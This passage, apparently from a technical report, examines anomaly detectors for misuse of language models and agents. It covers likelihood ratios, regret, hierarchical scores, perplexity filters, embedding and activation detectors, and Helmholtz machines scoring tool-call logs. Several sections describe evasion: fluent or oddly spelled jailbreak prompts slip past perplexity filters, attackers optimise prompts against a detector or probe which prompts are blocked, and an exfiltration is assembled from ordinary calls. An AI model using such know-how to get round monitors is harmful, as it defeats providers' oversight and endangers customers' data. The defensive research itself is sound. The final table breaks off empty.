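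*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) applies the lemma to out-of-distribution inputs. The numerator of the likelihood ratio is then the probability of the input under the unfamiliar source. The ratio is the best score whether that source is a new class, a corruption of the data or a different domain.

A true ratio also avoids the problem with units of measurement that Le Lan and Dinh identified. Converting session lengths from seconds to logarithms divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels. The factor doesn't cancel if the second model is a constant, because an even spread over seconds isn't an even spread over logarithms. The ratio also can't restore details that the encoding has dropped.

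### Choosing the second model

A provider rarely knows M(x), so it usually needs a substitute. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that the ratio is the principled method and that the plain likelihood is a special case in which the second model is a constant.

Zhang and Wischik see no paradox in a model of photographs giving house numbers low scores, since even a perfect model can do this. For example, if the training data follows a standard bell curve and the unfamiliar data follows one with the same centre that is a tenth as wide, the likelihood has an AUROC of 0.06, while the ratio of the two densities has one of 0.94. They accept low likelihood as a test for outliers, meaning events that are rare under the training distribution, but object to using it to decide which of two distributions an event came from.

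They also show that several published corrections are ratios with different second models.

| Second model | What it assumes about unfamiliar data |
|---|---|
| A constant | It is spread evenly over the representation |
| A file compressor, as in the method of Serrà and colleagues | Inputs that compress well are more probable |
| A model trained on randomly altered normal data | It has the same background as normal data but not the same meaning |
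| A model that sees only small neighbourhoods of an image | It has the same local detail but a different overall arrangement |
| A model of a broad collection of other data | It resembles that collection |

Each of these has a possible equivalent for AI traffic. A builder could train a second Helmholtz machine on sessions with some calls swapped at random, or on traffic from many other agents. These ideas are untested, and a poor choice of training data can make the detector worse.

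For example, the second model could treat the three flags as independent and record only how often each one is on. Subtracting its score from the first model's leaves 1.4 bits for the theft-like event (1,0,1), but 1.8 bits for (0,1,0), a harmless session that runs tests without reading a file. The subtraction removes the rarity of outside calls, which was the most useful evidence of theft. The remaining score reflects how unusual the combination of flags is, and the harmless session's combination is more unusual.

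Zhang and Wischik do not settle which second models work for many kinds of unfamiliar data. They note that real data from other sources has worked better than altered normal data, probably because it is more like the data the detector later receives.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested this idea on text in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024). Their normal model was a language model fine-tuned on ordinary examples, and their second model was the same model before fine-tuning. They reasoned that unfamiliar text is still human language, whereas using a constant in place of the second model's score would treat that text as random typing.

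With newsgroup posts as the normal data and film-review sentences as the unfamiliar data, the plain likelihood scored an AUROC of 0.008 and the ratio scored 1.000. The sentences were much shorter than the posts, so they had higher likelihoods whatever they were about. The bias towards simple inputs therefore occurs in text as well as in images, at least when the likelihood covers the whole text.

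The researchers also tested spam detection, which is closer to catching misuse. The table shows the AUROC for a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

| Messages | Likelihood | Ratio with the general model | Ratio with a model fine-tuned on spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| SpamAssassin emails | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| Text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 | 1.000 |

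The general model made detection worse for text messages. Zhang and colleagues explain that spammers misspell words to get past filters, so their messages don't look like ordinary language. Jailbreak prompts that use odd spellings or encodings would probably cause the same problem.

A second model trained on spam worked best in every row, but it needs labelled spam, and a provider with labels can train a classifier instead. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains that a model that predicts which of two sources an input belongs to can give the likelihood ratio directly, without modelling either source separately. On the text messages, a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, had an AUROC of 0.997.

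Training a second Helmholtz machine on known misuse would follow the 1995 digit experiment, which used one machine per class. This might help a reviewer, who could compare the two machines' scores for each flag. There is no evidence that it would be more accurate than a classifier.

### Likelihood regret

Two other methods compare explanations within a single trained model, so they don't need a second one. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, compare the recognition network's explanation with the best explanation available for that particular input. For an event x, the procedure is:

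1. Compute the free energy F(x, Q), using the explanation Q from the recognition network.
2. Keep the generative model fixed and adjust the explanation for this event alone, until the free energy stops falling. Call the result Q*.
3. Subtract: regret(x) = F(x, Q) − F(x, Q*).

A recognition network trained on ordinary data should already explain a familiar input well, so the adjustment gains little. An unfamiliar input usually leaves more room for improvement.

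In the three-flag example, undecided recognition raised the score of (1,1,1) from 8.07 to 9.54 bits. Adjusting the explanation for that event removes the whole excess, so the regret is 1.47 bits.

Xiao and colleagues tested this score on variational autoencoders. The table shows the AUROC for a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. The background ratio uses a second autoencoder trained on randomly altered photographs.

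| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Complexity subtracted (PNG) | Background ratio | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.008 | 0.994 | 0.792 | 0.998 |
| House numbers | 0.193 | 0.912 | 0.265 | 0.875 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.465 | 0.641 | 0.447 | 0.714 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Single colour | 0.258 | 1.000 | 0.470 | 0.974 |

Regret wasn't the best method in every row, but it was the only one that never failed badly. Faces remained difficult for all four.

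The complexity correction failed on random noise in the autoencoder, which matters because a Helmholtz machine's design is closer to an autoencoder than to a flow. Noise scored only 1.86 bits per dimension above photographs in the autoencoder, compared with 5.33 in a flow. Noise also compresses very badly, so subtracting the compressed size more than cancelled the autoencoder's small difference. A correction that works for one type of density model may therefore fail for another.

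The generative model had to stay fixed for the score to work. In a test with clothing as the normal data and handwritten digits as the unfamiliar data, optimising both networks for each image lowered the AUROC from 0.988 to 0.124. A model that can change all its weights can fit any single image, familiar or not.

Xiao and colleagues describe regret as a log-likelihood ratio, but both terms use the same generative model, so the true likelihood cancels out. The regret therefore measures the amortisation gap for one event, which is the error that comes from using a single recognition network for every input. If recognition were exact, the regret would be zero for every event, including the theft. Improving the recognition network on unfamiliar inputs, as Mishra and colleagues did, would weaken this detector.

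The number of samples has to be chosen carefully for the same reason. The published procedure estimates both terms by importance sampling, and with enough samples both estimates approach the same likelihood, so the regret approaches zero.

No one has published a test of likelihood regret on a Helmholtz machine, so this method is an extrapolation. A program would start from the probabilities the recognition network gives each hidden unit, then adjust them to fit the single event. With only a few hidden units, it could adjust one at a time. With more, it would need gradient estimates, which are noisy for on-off units but improve with many samples.

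Wake-sleep training would also give some ordinary events a nonzero regret. The earlier email with two possible causes would have a regret of about 0.8 bits. A builder would therefore have to compare a new event's regret with the regrets of held-out normal events, some of which are ambiguous in the same way.

Xiao and colleagues computed the regret of one image in less than 0.3 seconds on average. At that speed, scoring Salesforce's 1.8 million prompts a day would occupy about six processors full time, and hardware has improved since 2020.

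### Testing the high-level explanation

A model with several hidden layers can explain an unfamiliar input well in its lower layers even when nothing in the upper layers fits. In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) found evidence of this in variational autoencoders with several hidden layers. They trained one model on clothing and another on handwritten digits, then gave both the same images. The two models' features were strongly correlated in the early layers and less so in later ones. The clothing model could also reconstruct digits accurately from its lowest hidden layer, but reconstructions from its higher layers looked increasingly like clothing.

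Their score measures how much worse the description becomes when the model has to rely on its upper layers. Let u stand for the hidden layers above level k, and l for the k layers below. The ordinary free energy takes both from the recognition network:

F(x) = average of [log₂ Q(l, u | x) − log₂ P(x, l, u)], with l and u drawn from Q.

The alternative keeps the upper layers but draws the lower ones from the generative model, as if it were producing an artificial event with the same high-level causes:

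Fₖ(x) = average of [log₂ Q(u | x) − log₂ P(u) − log₂ P(x | l)], with u drawn from Q and l from P(l | u).

The score is Fₖ(x) − F(x). As with regret, the likelihood cancels, and only a difference between two recognition gaps remains.

The model trained on clothing used 0.420 bits per pixel to encode new clothing images and 0.317 to encode digits, so its likelihood wrongly ranked the digits as more familiar. Resampling the lowest layer raised these figures to 0.476 and 0.601, an increase of about 44 bits per 784-pixel image for clothing and 223 bits for digits. Scoring images by this increase instead of by likelihood raised the AUROC from 0.268 to 0.964, and to 0.984 when Havtorn and colleagues used 250 importance samples to estimate the likelihood more closely.

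The new score distinguished photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.811 using four hidden layers and 0.891 using a more elaborate ten-layer model. Likelihood regret had an AUROC of 0.875 on the same pair. The new score takes less computation than regret because it needs a few extra passes through the networks and no optimisation for each input.

The published figures are somewhat optimistic, since Havtorn and colleagues reported results for the value of k that worked best on each unfamiliar dataset. For practical use, they suggest computing the score at every level and flagging an input if any score is unusual. Each added level gives ordinary events another chance to cause a false alarm, so the threshold has to account for the number of levels.

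This score seems well suited to a Helmholtz machine, although again no test has been published. The recognition network would run upwards from the event as in the wake phase, and the generative model would then run back down from level k as in the sleep phase. On-off units cause no difficulty, because the method needs only samples and probabilities.

The earlier example of a machine with layers for jobs, activities and flags shows what the score might add. As before, the activity "sending a customer their data" has a probability of 1/1,000 during bug fixing, and `git bisect` has a probability of 1/10,000, with no hidden unit to account for it. Suppose also that the activity has a probability of 95% when the job is preparing customer data, and that the email flag comes on 90% of the time with this activity and once in a million times without it. The table counts only the bits that the unusual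 call adds, and assumes that recognition identifies the job and the activity correctly.

| Session | Ordinary cost | Cost with activities resampled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix with `git bisect` | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| Bug fix with customer data emailed out | 10.1 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| Customer-data job with the same email | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

`git bisect` adds nothing to the new score because the command is equally improbable before and after resampling. The email from the bug-fixing session is much less probable after resampling, because that job almost never produces the activity that would explain the email.

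The score depends on the top layer. If the recognition network infers from the email that the job was to prepare customer data, the theft gets the same 0.9 bits as honest work. Havtorn and colleagues also warn that their score would probably fail when the difference is in low-level details. A theft that differs from an honest email only in the recipient's address could be such a case.

The sizes of the hidden layers affect the result too. In *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) kept the total number of hidden variables roughly fixed in models with three hidden layers and set the ratio between the size of each layer and the one below it to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The best ratio was 0.75 for clothing, 0.5 for handwritten digits and 0.25 for CIFAR-10 photographs. At 0.1, the top layer of the photograph model had only two variables and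 its reconstructions were uninformative.

For a given kind of normal data, the same ratio between layer sizes worked best against nearly all the unfamiliar datasets tested. If this holds for traffic, a builder could choose the layer sizes using a few known attacks and expect those sizes to work for other attacks. For example, with 84 hidden units in three layers, a ratio of 0.5 gives layers of 48, 24 and 12, and a ratio of 0.25 gives 64, 16 and 4. The experiments used continuous variables and images, so they don't show which ratio would be better for on-off units and agent logs.

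### Whether the scores answer the right question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that most detectors don't measure whether an input comes from a different source. Much of the paper is about classifiers. A network trained to tell cars from trucks was as confident about pictures of dogs as it was about trucks, because its confidence is only about which of the two labels fits better. The paper makes a similar objection to generative models, which estimate how probable an input is under the normal source, not whether another source explains it better.

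One of the paper's examples is a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If a model learns the frequency of every breed, a typical dog looks about 100 times more unusual than a typical cat, a difference of 6.6 bits. This difference is useless for detecting other animals. A detector for agent traffic would have the same problem if its flags distinguished hundreds of harmless `git` commands but only a few kinds of email.

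The paper also tests whether a better generative model solves the problem. Besides the Gaussian models whose detection improved as their fit got worse, the researchers trained flows of various sizes on celebrity faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 photographs. The flows with the worst likelihoods detected poorly, but beyond a certain point, further gains in likelihood made detection worse. A large diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected unfamiliar plants and animals reasonably well but failed on textures. It had never trained on these textures, yet it could often reconstruct them accurately from noisy versions.

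These results concern the plain likelihood, not the ratio, which the paper itself derives from Bayes' rule as the quantity a detector should estimate. Starting from that derivation, the best reply to the critique is that every score that ranks events implies some second model, and so makes an assumption about unfamiliar data. A likelihood score is justified when its implied assumption is reasonable for the chosen representation.

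Järve and colleagues give some support for this reply. They measured density in an image classifier's internal representation instead of in pixels, and achieved an AUROC of 0.869 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and the similar photographs of CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. A flow trained on pixels achieved 0.582 on the same pair in tests by Serrà and colleagues. However, the classifier had learned from labels, so its representation already contained information about which differences matter.

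The reply convincingly defends ratios in principle, but it doesn't supply the second model that a ratio needs. Examples of misuse help only as far as new misuse resembles them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* shows this with a classifier that had an extra class for unfamiliar objects. Its familiar classes were keyboards and porcupines, and its examples of unfamiliar objects were cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

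Regret and the hierarchical score don't need examples of misuse, but they assume that the networks explain misuse worse than ordinary work. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* adds that ratio and regret methods reduce the model's output to one or a few numbers, which discards information about where the explanation failed. A Helmholtz machine could keep each layer's score separate. A few dozen confirmed misuse cases might then be enough to show which layers deserve the most weight, even if they were too few to train a misuse model.

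## Scoring prompts

Most of a prompt's likelihood score reflects its language, length, topic and wording. Little of it, if any, reflects what the user wants to do. In a generative model whose hidden causes include language and topic, a prompt with one clear explanation scores roughly

score ≈ −log₂ P(language) − log₂ P(topic | language) − log₂ P(words | language, topic).

If one prompt in 1,000 is in Welsh, the first term adds about 10 bits to the score of every Welsh prompt. If one English prompt in 1,000 asks for a stranger's home address, the second term adds about 10 bits to the score of each such request. Based on these two terms, a reviewer has no reason to open the address request before a Welsh question about invoices. The third term grows with every word. In the test described earlier, this made short film-review sentences look more normal than the longer newsgroup posts the model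 had trained on.

Sometimes a prompt's text doesn't reveal its purpose. An account manager and a thief using the manager's login can both type "email customers.csv to this address". Any detector that reads only the prompt has to give both prompts the same score.

### Perplexity filters

The simplest relative of the proposed detector is a perplexity filter. It takes a language model's probability for each token of the prompt and computes

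perplexity = exp[−(1/n) · Σ ln P(token | earlier tokens)],

where n is the number of tokens. The exponent is the negative log-likelihood divided by length. The filter flags prompts whose perplexity is above a threshold. Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas proposed the filter for detecting attacks on language models in 2023, and Neel Jain and colleagues studied it as a baseline defence the same year.

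Dividing a prompt's score by its length stops long prompts from looking strange merely because they are long, but it also reduces the effect of a short odd passage on the score. In the table, ordinary tokens score 4 bits each, tokens in a technical prompt score 5, and odd tokens score 14.

| Prompt | Total bits | Bits per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ordinary tokens | 800 | 4.0 | 16 |
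| 190 ordinary tokens and 10 odd ones | 900 | 4.5 | 23 |
| 200 technical tokens | 1,000 | 5.0 | 32 |
| 10 ordinary tokens and 10 odd ones | 180 | 9.0 | 512 |

Averaging the score per token makes the odd passage obvious in a prompt of 20 tokens, but a 200-token prompt containing it looks less suspicious than a harmless technical question. Totalling the score avoids this dilution, but 225 ordinary tokens also total 900 bits, so a high total can reflect length rather than oddness. A Helmholtz machine on word flags would have the same problem with length, because its score is a sum.

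Scoring every run of ten tokens separately would find the passage. But a harmless prompt can contain dozens of these runs, and any of them could be unusual because it includes a part number or a surname, so the threshold would have to rise to avoid flagging the prompt.

### Hostile prompts that look more normal than harmless ones

*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared perplexity with other detectors on 28 families of hand-written hostile prompts. The harmless prompts came from public collections of conversations, reasoning problems and language exercises. For prompts aimed at Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, perplexity's AUROC ranged from 0.003 to 0.999.

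| AUROC of perplexity | Number of families |
|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 12 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 7 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 2 |
| Below 0.01 | 7 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the hostile prompts usually had lower perplexity than the harmless ones. At 0.003, a random hostile prompt has higher perplexity than a random harmless one in only about 3 of 1,000 pairs. Chen, Xia and colleagues call this "reverse detection". They suggest that the hostile prompts are meaningful, readable text and that the harmless ones have fairly high perplexity.

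Reversing the filter would detect those seven families but miss the twelve that it now detects well. A typicality test, which flags scores that are too high or too low, could catch both groups but not the families in between. A provider also cannot rely on knowing the kind of prompt in advance, since two closely related families had AUROCs of 0.13 and 0.97. The average AUROC over all 28 families is 0.61, but almost none of them are close to it.

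Automatically generated prompts showed the same split. For two methods that produce unreadable prompts, the AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.99 on all six target models. For a third method, which produces readable prompts, it was between 0.11 and 0.32 on the four models tested. The target models are old, but that matters little because perplexity depends on the text and hardly changed between targets. A stronger language model would compute different perplexities, but it would still assign high probability to fluent text.

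Chen, Xia and colleagues propose scoring the start of the answer instead of the prompt. Their detector adds a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant", and measures how confident the model is in the first token of its response. It flags the prompt when confidence is low. On Vicuna-7B, its AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.91 over the same 28 families, so it beat chance on all of them. But it needed a setting tuned on training data, and it did worse than perplexity on most of the families that perplexity detects well.

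### Modelling the embeddings of safe prompts

Embeddings depend less on exact wording than token probabilities do. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, built a detector on them called T3, which learns from safe prompts alone:

1. Three public text encoders each turn the prompt into an embedding.
2. For each encoder, T3 compares the prompt with a reference set of safe prompts, using neighbourhoods. A neighbourhood is the smallest ball around a point that contains its k nearest neighbours from its own set.
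3. This comparison gives four numbers: whether any reference prompt's neighbourhood contains the new prompt, how many do, what share of the reference prompts lie in the new prompt's own neighbourhood, and whether any lie there at all.
4. A density model, fitted to the resulting twelve numbers for safe prompts, gives the anomaly score. It is either a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data.

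The safe data consisted of about 40,000 prompts from three collections of instructions and conversations. The table shows the false positive rate when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the harmful examples.

| Harmful examples | Mixture | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval, offensive posts | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Civil Comments, toxic comments | 20.8% | 17.2% |
| AdvBench, harmful instructions | 15.8% | 17.3% |
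| JailbreakBench, harmful requests | 53.6% | 45.4% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| BeaverTails, harmful questions | 78.5% | 87.6% |
| XSTest, prompts near the border of safety | 81.4% | 87.6% |

T3 beat most classifiers trained on labelled harm, often by a wide margin, but not all of them on every benchmark. On HarmBench, for example, Llama Guard 3 had a false positive rate of 36% when scored by its output probabilities.

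The table suggests that much of T3's success comes from recognising style. In each test, the harmful examples came from the benchmark, while the safe ones came from T3's own held-out data. An offensive post differs from an instruction to an assistant in form as well as content, so recognising the form alone would give a low false positive rate. Most of the lower rows contain harmful requests phrased much like ordinary ones, and on those T3 would have to flag about half or more of the safe prompts to catch 95% of the harmful ones.

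Two of the four features depend on a prompt's neighbourhood among the other prompts under test, so its score can change with the batch it arrives in. If many similar harmful prompts arrive together, their neighbourhoods shrink and contain fewer safe reference prompts, which makes each look more anomalous. This effect wouldn't help detect a single harmful prompt among ordinary ones.

Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into vLLM, a program that serves language models, and checked the output every 20 tokens. This added only 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000. About 1,000 safe examples were enough for an AUROC near 0.9, so a new service could start with little data.

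### Modelling the language model's activations

The local-sparsity detector of Chen, Kur and colleagues models activations at the last token of the language model's response, so it can only judge a prompt after the model has answered it. The safe training data included correct refusals of hostile prompts, so the detector should treat a misuse attempt that the model refuses as normal.

The detector passes the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents them with 16,384 features. In some of the models, only about a hundred of these are active at once. The detector then groups the safe examples into clusters and keeps the features that are active most often. A new example's score is its distance to the nearest cluster centre, measured on those features alone.

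Sparse features, which resemble a Helmholtz machine's hidden units when most of those units are off, improved a clustering detector. Averaged over the five larger language models, its AUROC was 0.69 with a representation learned from the raw activations and 0.81 with sparse features. Keeping only the frequent features and changing the distance measure raised it to 0.90. But the Gaussian mixture also reached 0.90 on the raw activations, so the sparse representation compensated for a weak scoring rule but did not beat a simple density model.

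The share of unsafe examples caught also depends on how the categories are weighted. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector caught 26% to 68%, depending on the language model, when harmful requests, toxic language and jailbreaks had equal weight. When all the unsafe examples were pooled, it caught 0% to 30%, which suggests that the largest categories were the hardest to detect.

*FrameShield*, from *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026), also models activations, but splits them into two hidden causes, the prompt's goal and its framing (how the request is presented). Two encoders extract a representation of each from the activations, and a decoder reconstructs the activations from both. Training uses pairs of prompts that share a goal but differ in framing, or the reverse. The anomaly detector uses only the framing representation. It learns the main directions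 in which framing varies across about 1,200 benign prompts, and flags a new prompt whose framing lies too far outside them.

A Helmholtz machine could likewise score one group of hidden units separately. But the results also show how hard it is to separate causes. With Llama 3, the framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing representation, and the goal explained 18%. Farzam and colleagues had pairs in which they knew both the goal and the framing, while wake-sleep would have to find these causes without that knowledge.

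The detector's accuracy across eight language models ranged from 0.58 to 0.82 when it used the last layer, and from 0.74 to 0.94 when the researchers used harmful examples to choose the layer. Accuracy counts false alarms and missed attacks together. The threshold was the 95th percentile, which should flag about 5% of benign prompts. But for Llama 2, the last-layer version had an accuracy of 0.58 and an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.70. If half of the test prompts were benign, those figures imply that it flagged about 80% of the benign ones.

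### An autoencoder for images and text

*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the detector closest in form to a pair of recognition and generative networks. It is designed for models that accept both images and text, and it also starts from activations. For each layer, a simple classifier estimates the probability that the model treats the input as unsafe. An autoencoder then compresses and reconstructs the list of probabilities, one per reliable layer. The autoencoder was trained on 320 safe inputs, so it should reconstruct safe patterns well and others badly, and its reconstruction error is used as the score.

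The encoder acts as a recognition network and the decoder as a generative model. However, the encoder gives a single code instead of a distribution over causes, and the model assigns no probability to that code. The score therefore doesn't penalize improbable codes, so a strange input can score as normal if some code reconstructs it accurately, even if that code is rare in safe traffic.

The AUROC was at least 0.9997 for five kinds of attack on each of three models. Liang and colleagues explain that the attacks are mainly designed to change the model's output, and leave signs of an unsafe request in the middle layers. However, much of the detection happens before the autoencoder, in layer classifiers trained on 100 labelled pairs of safe and unsafe inputs. The pairs contained no attacks, but the detector learned from them which differences matter. *FrameShield* also used harmful prompts to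 learn its representation, so only T3 and the local-sparsity detector were trained entirely on safe examples.

The safe training inputs were questions about everyday pictures, such as whether a vehicle is tall, and the unsafe ones asked for help with crimes. A classifier could partly separate the two by subject, so a provider should test such a detector on harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose, before using it.

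### When the user knows about the detector

Ganguly and colleagues argue that hostile prompts must depart from natural language to work. The perplexity results count against this as a general rule, since nine of the 28 hand-written families usually had lower perplexity than harmless prompts. T3's false positive rates on harmful requests also suggest that many such requests are close to ordinary text in the embeddings.

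A low score means that normal users would plausibly write the prompt, but it doesn't limit the harm the prompt could do. With a threshold of T bits, every prompt that passes has a probability of at least 2⁻ᵀ. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 2ᵀ different prompts can pass. At 500 bits, the limit is about 10¹⁵⁰. A useful detector has to let a huge number of prompts through, and nothing in its training ensures that they are harmless.

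A false positive rate is an average over people who write without thinking about the detector. Someone trying to avoid detection can choose ordinary words, so no similar average describes them.

Chen, Xia and colleagues measured how much knowing about a detector helps an attacker. When prompts were optimised against both their detector and the language model it protected, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. It stayed at about 0.9 for prompts optimised against a different language model. They suggest keeping the detector secret. That may help for a while, but users can learn something about the detector from which of their prompts get blocked. They learn less if the provider only sends alerts to reviewers instead of blocking prompts.

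### What a bound can guarantee

The theorems behind these detectors don't provide another kind of protection, a guarantee that small changes to an input can't change its score much. Ganguly and colleagues prove that certain differences between whole distributions change the average values of T3's features. Chen, Kur and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with enough safe data, a fitted detector agrees with its ideal version on nearly all safe inputs. They add that local sparsity alone isn't enough to determine whether the ideal version separates safe inputs from unsafe ones.

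For a Helmholtz machine with on-off flags, a bound follows from the model itself. Given the hidden units, the flags are independent. Turning one flag on therefore multiplies the probability of each explanation by p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of that flag under the explanation. The change in the exact score must lie between the smallest and largest values of

log₂[(1 − p) / p].

In the three-flag example, an outside call has a probability of 0.01 in a coding session and 0.05 in a chat, so adding the call must raise the score by 4.25 to 6.63 bits, whatever the other flags are. In the earlier table, the call adds 4.27 bits to the empty session and 6.59 bits to the ordinary coding session, both within that range.

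A builder can use each flag's bias and weights to calculate a limit on how much changing that flag can change an event's exact score. If the exact score is 30 bits above the threshold and no flag can change it by more than 10 bits, the event stays above the threshold after any two flags change. This also holds for the free energy, because recognition error can only raise it above the exact score.

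However, the guarantee applies to flags, and a small change in wording can alter many of them. A paraphrase may replace every word without changing the meaning. Changing the recipient may alter only one flag, yet turn a routine email into a theft. The bound is therefore more useful for permissions and recipients than for vocabulary. With embeddings, the bound would also have to cover the encoder, because the Helmholtz machine's weights don't limit how the encoder's output can change.

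### Unusual but legitimate users

False alarms will fall mostly on people whose prompts were rare in the training data. These people include speakers of less common languages, programmers who use old systems, and specialists such as toxicologists and security researchers. An overall false positive rate can hide this. If 2% of prompts come from such a group and the detector flags half of them, it can flag 4.1% of everyone else's and still have an overall rate of 5%.

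Chen, Kur and colleagues found a similar imbalance even among familiar safe examples. With Llama 3, they examined 98 clusters of these examples under a single threshold that flagged 5% overall. The detector flagged nothing in 71 clusters, but more than half of the examples in seven others. If one of those seven corresponded to a single profession or language, its users would trigger false alarms most of the time.

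The false positive rate on the two unfamiliar harmless domains described in the first section also varied with the language model. It was 83% with Qwen3, 62% with Gemma 4 and 16% with Llama 3. These differences would be hard to predict, so a provider can't assume that a rate measured on one model will hold after it switches to another.

T3's tests on languages and code don't measure these false alarms. After training on English prompts, the version with a support vector machine had an AUROC of about 0.98 on toxic prompts in each of 14 languages. In the test on code that violated a policy, its false positive rate was below 1%. The safe examples in both tests came from T3's general-purpose English data, so a detector that flagged every Polish prompt, or all code, could do just as well. A provider needs a test that compares harmful Polish prompts with harmless Polish ones, and malicious code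 with ordinary code.

On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look risky, T3 had a false positive rate of 22% with the mixture and 25% with the support vector machine, compared with 15% for Llama Guard 3. Ganguly and colleagues tried to lower T3's rates by having a language model write a short safety analysis to place before each prompt. The rates instead rose to 33% and 41%, probably because the analysis made borderline prompts look more like harmful ones.

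Chen, Kur and colleagues adjusted the scores separately in each cluster, a correction that can work with far fewer labels than the 1% mentioned earlier. With roughly ten labelled unsafe examples, ten from the unfamiliar harmless domains, and plenty of ordinary safe data, it raised the AUROC across the six language models from 0.27–0.75 to 0.73–0.89. It works because unsafe examples and unfamiliar harmless ones mostly fall into different clusters.

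A Helmholtz machine could make a similar correction by leaving the bits that encode the language out of the score. If a softmax group of hidden units represents the language, this removes the Welsh prompt's extra 10 bits, and the detector compares it with other Welsh prompts. The model will still predict the words poorly because it has few Welsh prompts to learn from, so the provider may also need a higher threshold for Welsh. But someone who notices the higher threshold could write in Welsh to avoid being flagged.

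## Scoring agent actions and tool calls

Scoring action logs avoids some of the problems of scoring prompts. A tool call records what an agent did, so rewording the request doesn't necessarily change it. A few dozen flags can describe a call, whereas a prompt requires a whole vocabulary. But logs are difficult to score in other ways, because the meaning of a call depends on the task and on the calls before it.

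### Why logs may suit the method, and why they may not

Many agents have only a few possible actions. RAS-Eval, the main collection of agent sessions in Zavrak's study of tool-call traffic, uses 34 tools, so each tool can have its own on-off unit. Other useful facts, such as whether the user approved the call, can be encoded the same way. This compact encoding weakens the bias towards simple events. Agents that repeat a few workflows also give the hidden units stable causes to learn.

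Other logs are much less regular. ATBench, another collection in the same study, has 2,084 tools across 999 sessions, and its median session has only two or three calls. That gives a model few examples of each tool to learn from. A coding agent may use few tools, but its tasks vary so much that almost any order of reads, edits and test runs can be legitimate.

A single argument can also make a call harmful. The attacks in RAS-Eval changed the arguments of calls, falsified the tools' responses, or did both. One of Zavrak's detectors caught 87% of the attacks that did both, but only 37% of those that changed arguments alone. Replacing one file path with another barely changes a call's embedding. This detector was trained on labelled attacks, so a model of normal traffic would probably miss at least as many of these changes.

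### A Helmholtz machine for sequences

The machines in earlier sections treat an event as a fixed list of features. Hinton, Dayan and colleagues (1995) extended wake-sleep to sequences in *The Helmholtz Machine Through Time*, using a simple algorithm that learns online, as the data arrives. They state that the machine's hidden representations can be exponentially more powerful than those of a hidden Markov model, a sequence model that is in exactly one of a fixed list of states at each step. Ten on-off units have 1,024 combinations, so a hidden Markov model would need 1,024 states to store as much information. It would then need about a million transition probabilities, while the ten units need only about a hundred weights from one step to the next.

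For tool calls, let x_t be the call at step t and h_t the states of the hidden units at that step. A simple version of the generative model draws each hidden state from the previous one, and then draws the call from the hidden state:

P(x, h) = product over t of P(h_t | h_{t−1}) · P(x_t | h_t).

The recognition network estimates h_t from the new call and its own previous estimate. In the wake phase, it runs through a logged session from start to finish, and the generative weights learn to predict each hidden state and each call. In the sleep phase, the generative model produces an artificial session, and the recognition weights learn to recover its hidden states.

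Because the probability of a session is a product over steps, its free energy is a sum over steps. Step t contributes

F_t = average of [log₂ Q(h_t | h_{t−1}, x_t) − log₂ P(h_t | h_{t−1}) − log₂ P(x_t | h_t)],

where the average is over hidden states drawn from Q. As with the separate scores for each layer, a step can be expensive because the hidden state changes in a rare way or because the call doesn't fit the state. The program can compute this cost as soon as the agent proposes a call, so a provider could hold back an email before the agent sends it.

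When scoring during a session, the recognition network has to infer the agent's purpose without the later calls. For example, when the coding agent reads `customers.csv`, it might be debugging or preparing a report, and the next call may show which. The exact posterior for the whole session uses that call, so scoring without it adds to the recognition gap. It would make sense to rescore finished sessions with a network that processes the log in both directions.

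### A theft made of common calls

Suppose an agent prepares reports from customer data. In half of its sessions, the report is for an outside partner, and the agent reads the customer file, masks the names, formats a table and emails it. In the other half, the report is internal, and the agent reads the file, formats a table and saves it to a company folder. A thief tells the agent to read the file, format a table and email it without masking the names. Every call in the theft is common in normal sessions, and so is every pair of consecutive calls.

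Suppose also that a machine's hidden units track the last call and whether the data still contains names. Once the table is ready, the model assigns a 99.9% probability to saving it if the names are still there, and to emailing it if they aren't. In each case, the other action gets the remaining 0.1%. The table of scores lists each session's exact score in bits under this model and two simpler ones.

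| Session | Each call alone | Each call given the previous one | With memory of the names |
|---|---|---|---|
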